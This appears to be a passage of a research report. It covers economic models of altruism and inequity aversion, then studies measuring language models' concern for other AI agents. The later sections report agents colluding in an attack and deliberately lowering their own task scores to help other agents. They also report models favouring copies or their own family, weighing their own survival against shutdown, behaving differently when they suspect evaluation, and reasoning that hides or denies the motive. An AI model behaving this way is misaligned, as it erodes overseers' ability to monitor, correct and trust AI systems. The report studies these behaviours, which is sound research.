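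Fehr and Schmidt made the same charge of flexibility against their critics, who preferred to explain behaviour by social norms that the framing of an experiment triggers. They argued that without a theory of which framing triggers which norm, this approach can explain any result after the fact. In a short rejoinder in *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked answered that the reply had not disputed any of their facts. They accepted that social preferences are real, but noted that about 90 per cent of people defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma after ten or so trials. Inequity aversion predicts this behaviour much better than it predicts the behaviour of beginners, but plain selfishness predicts it just as well.

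The critics seem right that the model did not predict the 83 per cent, since its parameters could have given anything from 50 to 83 per cent. Fehr and Schmidt seem right about the bonus contracts, because that prediction doesn't depend on the disputed choices. The uncertainty about β also doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 0.6 and 0.84 are both above the threshold of 0.4. A reviewer should therefore ask for the whole range of predictions that the first game's data allow.

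Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, offers a way to measure how well a theory predicts without being fitted to new data. Einsiedler drew parameters at random from the range considered plausible in earlier studies and used them, without refitting, to predict how people value lotteries. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted to the new data. A rival theory, in which people dislike disappointment, kept only 3 per cent, so nearly all of its success had come from fitting.

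Some models that explain behavior in one game can't explain it in another. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that models of team reasoning usually make utility depend on the sum of the payoffs. This explains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not how people choose in a *dictator game*, where one person divides a fixed amount, because every division has the same sum. Other models haven't yet been tested in more than one kind of game. The best utility function that Stanley and colleagues found has seven parameters and did well over a wide range of payoffs, but all their data came from dictator games.

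### Recognising altruism from choices alone

These tests take the model's formula as given. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) defines altruism without a formula. In the paper, a parent chooses something that affects both the parent and a descendant. The parent is described by a rule rather than a fixed ranking of the options. The rule turns any ranking the descendant might have into the ranking the parent acts on.

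One parent is *more altruistic* than another if the descendant prefers the first parent's choices, whatever the descendant's preferences and whatever options are available. (If a parent is indifferent between several options, the definition compares the sets of options the parents might pick.) Dziewulski and Woźny prove that this holds exactly when, for every pair of options, the first parent would choose the one the descendant prefers whenever the second parent would.

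They also define altruism in absolute terms. A parent's *core preferences* are those the parent follows when the descendant is indifferent. A parent is an altruist if they are more altruistic than someone who has the same core preferences and always acts on them. This means that whenever the descendant's preferences and the parent's core preferences favour the same option, an altruistic parent chooses it. Altruists can differ greatly in how they settle conflicts between the two.

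Under this definition, raising the plain concern weight λ does not make Row more altruistic, because Row still doesn't respond to what Column wants. Suppose Column is sure to cooperate, so that Row chooses between 3 points each and 5 for itself with nothing for Column. With λ = 0.5, Row picks 3 points each, and with λ = 0.3 it takes the 5. A Column that wants points for itself prefers the first choice, but a Column that wants Row to have as many points as possible prefers the second.

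Dziewulski and Woźny call such agents paternalistic, and they prove that if the descendant might have any of a wide enough range of preferences, no two different paternalists can be ranked by altruism. A higher λ on payoffs therefore means more altruism only if we know that the other agent wants its own payoff. Putting the weight on the other agent's utility makes Row respond to that agent's preferences, but Row's choices then depend on the arbitrary scale of that utility. The new definition avoids this dependence because it uses only preference rankings.

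Under the model, an altruist that gives tea to someone who wanted coffee must also give tea to anyone who prefers tea. Serving coffee to someone who prefers tea would go against both that person's wishes and the altruist's own core preferences. A reviewer could test an AI assistant for this consistency by varying what the user wants while keeping the options the same.

Dziewulski and Woźny's account covers only part of mutual recognition, however. They leave out reciprocity and inequity aversion because the descendant can't act in return, and they assume that the parent knows exactly what the descendant wants.

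### Sympathy and commitment

Core preferences separate what an agent would choose on its own account from what it actually chooses. The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* that economics needs such a distinction. He contrasted *sympathy*, in which another person's suffering makes you feel worse, with *commitment*, in which the suffering doesn't affect your welfare but you think it is wrong and are prepared to act against it. Helping out of sympathy is in one sense self-interested, because it relieves your distress. Commitment can lead you to choose something you expect to leave you worse off.

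Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since the small apple is what he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, and that he minds how he came to have it.

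The standard reply is that a utility function can represent commitment too, because it only has to describe choices. We can give a higher number to "taking the small apple when I choose first" than to "being left with the small apple". Sen knew that one can define a person's interests so that every choice serves them, but he objected that economists then use a single ranking to stand for the person's choices, interests and welfare. Being able to represent commitment with a utility function gives no reason to think that the numbers measure how well off the person is.

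An agent that cares about another's payoff can behave differently from one that cares only about what it sees of that payoff. Suppose Row has a λ of one half but gives weight only to what it sees happen to Column. If Column cooperates, Row gets a utility of 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting and watching. Suppose also that if Row looks away, it counts Column's payoff as 3. Defecting and looking away then gives Row 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, so it defects and looks away. A Row that gives the same weight to Column's actual payoff still cooperates. Both versions of Row have ordinary utility functions, but one depends on what Row observes and the other on what Column receives. A reviewer can tell them apart by giving the agent a way to avoid seeing bad outcomes for Column.

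### When a restatement is good enough

Failing some of these tests matters less to a designer than to a scientist. A utility function chosen to fit people's cooperation does little to explain why they cooperate, but it can still specify what an agent should do in cases nobody has listed, which is what a designer needs.

Andreoni and Miller treat giving as something people buy, whose price is the amount the giver loses for each point the other person gains. They defend this restatement on the grounds that it makes generosity predictable, even though it leaves open why people are generous. Students given 40 tokens passed on an average of 8 when each token was worth three times as much to themselves as to the other person, and 12.8 when it was worth three times as much to the other person.

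A reviewer can also check a trained agent against a specification like this. An agent with a λ of 0.4 on the other's payoff should pass on every token worth more than 1.5 times as much to the other as to itself, and keep every token worth less than that. If a trained agent splits its tokens evenly at many different prices, no single λ describes it, and it doesn't match the designer's specification. This defence fails if the designer has to pick a new λ for every game, because the reviewer then can't use the specification to predict the agent's behaviour in advance.

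A designer therefore most needs a model that rules out some behaviour and whose parameters stay the same from one game to the next. The table applies all five tests to the main models. Its last column shows whether an agent built on each model counts as an altruist under Dziewulski and Woźny's definition.

| Model | Can utilities over payoffs replace it? | Do choices vary when payoffs don't? | Example of what it rules out | Do its parameters carry over? | Altruist by its choices? |
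|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the other's payoff | Yes | No | Cooperating only with cooperators | Roughly, from giving to the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a more flexible formula | Only if the other wants its own payoff |
| Inequity aversion | Yes | No | Cooperating with a known defector | Disputed | No: it may refuse an offer that benefits both |
| Weight on the other's utility | Yes, for two agents with fixed weights | Only if agents can choose or change partners | Same as a weight on payoffs | Same as a weight on payoffs | Yes, if the weight is positive and the scale is fixed |
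| Levine's types | Only for a fixed partner | Yes, with the partner's character | Giving less weight to a kinder partner | Well in one test, which also supplied a parameter | Not covered: responds to character |
| Rabin's intentions | No | Yes, with beliefs and rejected options | Giving up points to help someone unkind | Only if the units of payoff stay the same | Not covered: reciprocity |
| Team reasoning | In a single game, by imitation | Yes, if the "we" frame changes | Both choosing Lo in Hi-Lo | Not to dictator games, if the team adds up payoffs | Not covered: the pair chooses |
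| Kantian utility | No | Yes, with who did what | Choosing Lo when κ is above ½ | Unclear: altruism fits giving equally well | No: it may choose Hi when both would gain from Lo |
| Changing concern weights | Only as one larger game | Yes, with past treatment | Depends on how the weights change | Only if the rule for changing them stays the same | Depends on whether earlier or later preferences count |

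## Measuring concern for others in language models

In every model so far, the modeler specified what the agent values, or at least what earns it a reward, but nobody specifies how much a language model should care about another agent. Developers train it on text, then on human ratings and assigned tasks, and observers have to infer any resulting concern from its behavior.

Measuring concern for others became a practical problem in 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that investigators from the evaluation group METR found agents lowering their own task scores to test techniques that would help the others. The agents may have cared about one another, but they may also have shared a goal or treated the whole group as themselves.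 These motives predict different behaviour in other situations. An agent that cares about its copy should keep helping even when their rewards are opposed, whereas an agent that helps because copies share its goals should stop.

### Separating motives by experiment

Perrault and Wilder (2026) use a causal diagram in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* to plan experiments that can tell such motives apart. In the diagram, a model's choices depend on its utility, which has a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part. The self-regarding part includes direct benefits, such as credits, and instrumental ones, such as a favour returned later or progress on a shared goal. The model's beliefs about the other model affect both the instrumental benefits and the other-regarding part.

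Suppose a model gives up 10 credits so that another model gets 40. The other's gain could raise the first model's utility because it cares about the other, or because it expects the other to spend the credits on something useful to both. The sacrifice alone can't show which. A researcher has to change something that affects one route and leaves the other alone, and Perrault and Wilder describe four ways to do this:

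| What the researcher changes | Informative result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that make cooperation pay, such as whether others learn of the choice | Behaviour changes, so instrumental reasoning plays a part | The model's concern for the other stays the same |
| The kind of payoff, such as pleasant tasks instead of credits | The model still gives, which suggests concern | The new payoff has little instrumental value |
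| The other's description, without changing how useful it is | Behaviour changes, which suggests concern | Both versions of the other are equally useful to the model |
| The other's description, in a way that changes how useful it is | Behaviour stays the same, which counts against instrumental reasoning | A change in concern doesn't exactly cancel the change in usefulness |

When the researcher changes how the partner is described, some results don't show whether the model cares about it. A model that treats two equally useful partners alike may care about both or neither. If it favours a more useful partner, it may do so only for that usefulness, or it may also care about that partner more. Any of the assumptions behind these experiments could fail, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several kinds of experiment.

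### Choosing between credits and survival

They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.) They told each model in the prompt that it was one of many instances on a platform, earned credits by completing tasks, and paid 10 credits a round for upkeep. An instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down permanently. The model then chose between two packages of work, each specifying what the model and another model would do and earn.

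In one kind of choice, both models had 100 credits, and one of them could either let the other earn 40 more or earn 40β itself. Its *exchange rate* is the β at which it picks each option half the time. For an agent that maximises own payoff + w · other's payoff, the exchange rate is w. A rate of 1 therefore corresponds to a concern weight λ of one half, which is enough to make cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

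In two other choices, one model needed one more credit to keep running. In the first, the model making the choice had a balance of 9 and could either earn that credit or earn nothing and let the other model earn 10,000. In the second, the other model needed the credit, and the model making the choice could either let it earn that credit or earn 100 itself. A final set of choices kept pay fixed and varied only the tasks. For example, Sol preferred labelling data to tutoring, and it could take on one tutoring task so that the other model could swap two or four of its tutoring tasks for labelling.

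The prompt described the other model in one of seven ways. Three of these were the model's "own continuation", a "fork" of it, and the same model with a different history. The other four described a different model, either with no further detail or with similar goals, similar capabilities, or a habit of spending spare resources on video games. In the baseline version, the other model would never learn of the choice. In a second version, future partners could see all choices. In a third, called repeated evaluation, the prompt told the model it was in a training exercise that rewarded each model for its credits, averaged over many runs.

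**Sol** had an exchange rate of 1 for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and a lower rate for the rest. It usually accepted shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for anyone else, including a fork. Apart from the label, the prompt described the continuation and the fork identically, with the same weights and context. Perrault and Wilder take them to be equally useful to Sol, and conclude that Sol's concern depends on how close the other model seems to itself. Sol was also most willing to give up its preferred tasks for its continuation, and did so about half the time. Publicity made it more generous with credits and tasks, so part of its cooperation was instrumental.

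Sol also tended to let its continuation shut down in return for 100 credits. This need not be callous, since an agent that simply added up the two models' credits would do the same, 100 being more than 1. But that agent would also shut down for a fork that gains 10,000, which Sol refused to do. No single concern weight produces both results. Sol behaves as if it also values its own survival, except when its continuation will carry on.

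Sol might regard the continuation as itself, in which case giving it 10,000 credits isn't altruistic. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that versions of a model that identified with different things, such as their weights or a goal, protected whatever they identified with. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that AI agents may not draw a strict line between self and other. If so, the gap between the continuation and fork results shows that the label matters to Sol, but not whether Sol has more concern for another agent or a broader concept of itself.

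**GLM**, like Sol, mixed the two motives. It put some value on keeping every kind of partner running, at about the same rate whether its choices were public or private. But making its choices public made it more generous to the models least like itself, both with credits and with preferred tasks.

Fable valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own. It accepted its own shutdown for their benefit, refused to let them be shut down, and almost always gave up the more varied set of tasks it preferred so that they could have more variety. Publicity changed its choices little, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to non-instrumental motives. An instrumental cooperator would have given less to strangers who would never find out. The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let be shut down in all three versions.

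The small effect of publicity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already accepts nearly every sacrifice has little room to accept more. Fable's generosity in the baseline, where nobody could repay it, is better evidence. Fable also refused to answer 43 of the 48 public prompts that asked whether it would shut down for its continuation, so that result is based on very little data.

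In the repeated evaluation, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative and mostly took credits for themselves. Fable began to value the credits of its continuation or fork above those of other models, and became more willing to let these copies shut down in exchange for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as Fable trying to maximise the total earned by models whose choices it can predict, a form of the cooperation through similarity described earlier.

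Some models also favour their own family in more realistic settings. Cassel and colleagues gave five models jobs such as managing a subagent or sharing a computing queue, and told them which model they were dealing with. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Groks worse. Averaged across settings, the gaps reached 13 percentage points.

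### Role-play and hidden motives

A language model can't spend credits, so the experiment relies on the model acting as if they had value. Perrault and Wilder suggest that researchers could instead train models to want a fictional currency, but nobody yet knows which method better predicts behaviour elsewhere. They also warn that current models have no firm dispositions in this area, and that changing the framing or the suggested role can change their behaviour dramatically. The single paragraph added about repeated evaluation had this effect on all three models.

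The causal diagram also omits the tendency to give whatever answer the experimenter seems to want. A model trained to look generous could make the same choices as Fable, whether or not its partner could repay it. "Non-instrumental" therefore covers habit and role-play as well as concern. Perrault and Wilder reply that language models are always inferring what people expect of them, and that their behaviour is what matters when they act in the real world.

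Some models evidently suspected that they were being tested. In a sample of 400 responses per model, GLM mentioned an evaluation, simulation or artificial scenario in 19 per cent of baseline responses and 46 per cent of those in the repeated evaluation. The figures for Fable were 4 and 29 per cent, while Sol mentioned one in 4 of its 400 responses. The prompt for the repeated evaluation stated that it was an evaluation, so a response that doesn't mention this doesn't show that the model was unaware of it.

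Researchers can't reliably identify a model's motive by reading its reasoning. Perrault and Wilder used a language model to check whether responses gave the reason that each manipulation was expected to trigger, such as reputation when choices were public. They could see GLM's full reasoning, and most of the change in its behaviour came from responses that stated the reason. But GLM also treated the video-game player differently when allocating tasks, without clearly saying why. They could see only summaries of Sol's reasoning, and in several cases these contained almost no trace of the motive. Cassel and colleagues found a similar gap when Claude dealt with another Claude. In 10 per cent of cases Claude said it was favouring its own family, in 3 per cent it denied this, and in most it didn't mention the other model's identity.

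### Estimates from economic games

Other researchers have assumed a formula for concern and estimated its weights from a model's choices. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, three games that people had already played. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with one player moving first, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people. They then fitted a utility function with weights for envy (α), guilt (β) and Kantian morality (κ):

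| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| α, dislike of being behind | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β, dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| κ, degree of morality | 0.05 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's β is above the 0.4 needed to return cooperation in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, while the human average is below it. But GPT-4o's choices barely changed when the payoffs did, so a fixed habit of cooperating could explain them as well as guilt does. Lu and colleagues treat the weights as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's true preferences. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated.

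*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more guilt (β = 0.54) than envy (α = 0.45) in a Gemma model from Google. A responder with that α should refuse any offer below about 24 per cent of the pot, but Gemma accepted every positive offer, so the estimates don't quite fit its behaviour.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated inequality aversion from models' choices in the dictator game. Converted from logarithms, its estimates of β, the dislike of being ahead, run from about 1.5 to 3.7 in eight open models, compared with human estimates of inequality aversion between 0.4 and 0.5. Taken literally, a β above 1 means that a model would rather throw away a dollar than be a dollar ahead. The dictator game can't establish this, because an equal split shows only that β is at least one half.

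Mistral Small 3.2's offers depended heavily on framing. It offered about 6 per cent of the pot when it advised the player who divided the money, and about 51 per cent when it took that player's role. Assigned personas can have as large an effect. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated the weight that each member of a pair put on its partner. This weight averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents running on Llama-3.3-70B. Among the agents, it was 0.39 when a cautious persona was paired with a neutral one, and zero when a risk-taking persona was paired with a neutral one.

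*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the most worrying discrepancy for cooperation. It fits three open models with a utility function that contains the same λ as this report's, along with terms for inequality and the environment. The estimate of λ was about one half in 15 simple choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study. It was close to zero in each of three social dilemmas, which were played with a scripted partner whose rule the model was given.

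A model might contribute little because it plans badly, even if it cares about its partner. Abels and colleagues therefore also estimated how far ahead each model plans, how often it repeats its last move and how often it chooses at random. They acknowledge that this can't separate preferences from errors with certainty. But the models also took more for themselves in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, than expected from their choices in the simple tasks. A generous split in a dictator game is therefore poor evidence that a language model will cooperate when cooperating reduces its own payoff.

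### Training a model on a chosen utility function

If a model's concern for others is hard to measure, a developer might try to replace it with a known one. Lu and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o to be selfish, or to balance self-interest with Kantian morality. It cooperated at high rates under both prompts. They then fine-tuned two copies (trained them further on new examples), each on 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with worked solutions. One copy's solutions maximised the player's own payoff, and the other's maximised Kantian utility with κ = 0.5.

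| | Before training | Selfish copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Estimated β (target 0) | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Estimated κ (target 0 or 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The training clearly changed how the copies responded to a cooperator, and the Kantian copy's κ came close to its target. But the selfish copy always cooperated as first mover, even though its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. In one game, they implied about 50 points from defecting and 28 from cooperating. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because cooperating first was the best move in many of the training examples they chose.

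The ultimatum game, which was not in the training set, is a more revealing test. A selfish player should accept any offer that beats rejection, and Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player should too. When the proposer kept 85 points and offered 15, and rejection would have left each player with 10, the original GPT-4o accepted 54 per cent of the time, the Kantian copy 2 per cent, and the selfish copy never. Training changed how the copies behaved but did not give either one the utility function used to generate its training examples.

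### Whether there is a utility function to find

In one sense, every language model has a utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, such as A or B, it picks option i with probability:

e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Here z is the score the network computes for each option. Economists use the same formula for people who maximise utility with some randomness, so a researcher can read the scores as utilities. But this reading is possible for any model and any set of options, so it only restates the scores unless the utilities stay the same when something irrelevant changes. The models in that study made coherent choices about economic content, but irrelevant features of the question also affected their choices.

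Stronger models do better on such checks. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as models grow, their stated preferences are less often circular and fit a utility function more closely. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same trend when 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, though several models also strongly favoured options because of their position in the list. These studies measure consistency, which a perfectly selfish model could also achieve.

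There is some evidence that generous choices in different games have a common cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured how Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity differed between prompts that called it generous and prompts that called it selfish. They then added this difference to the model's activity in other games. In a game about trusting a partner with money, this raised the average investment from 16 to 43 per cent of what the model had, and subtracting the difference lowered it to 3 per cent. Answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. Because the researchers found the difference by telling the model to play a generous or a selfish character, it may represent the character more than any concern for the partner.

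A model's description of its own goals is a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred how four models weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms in medical decisions. The models' choices were partly consistent with a single set of weights, but all four did poorly when asked to describe those weights or adopt different ones.

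Models' concern for others also varies with the form of help. In Cassel and colleagues' tests, Grok was the most willing to give up its place in a computing queue for another agent, yet it almost never comforted a subagent that had received abuse. Claude comforted the subagent most often but gave up fewer places in the queue than Grok. A single λ for each model can't capture this difference, because it would rank the models in the same order on both tests.

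Helping also depends on how many turns agents have and what they are instructed to do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that the rate at which agents did favours for another agent fell from 86 per cent when they had 15 turns for each task of their own to 43 per cent with 8 turns and zero with 4. A fixed concern weight could explain this decline, because giving up a turn is a greater sacrifice when turns are scarce, but it can't explain why adding one instruction to help where possible brought the rate back to 87 per cent with only 4 turns.

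It therefore makes more sense to attribute a utility function to a model together with its prompt and situation than to the model alone. Still, Abels and colleagues found that weights and planning habits estimated in one dilemma predicted choices in another, usually at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly followed its instructions. The estimated λ in the games averaged 0.05 when they told models to care only about themselves and 0.93 when they told them to care only about their partner. A developer who wants to know how an agent will treat others should test it in dilemmas like those it will face, using the prompt it will have.
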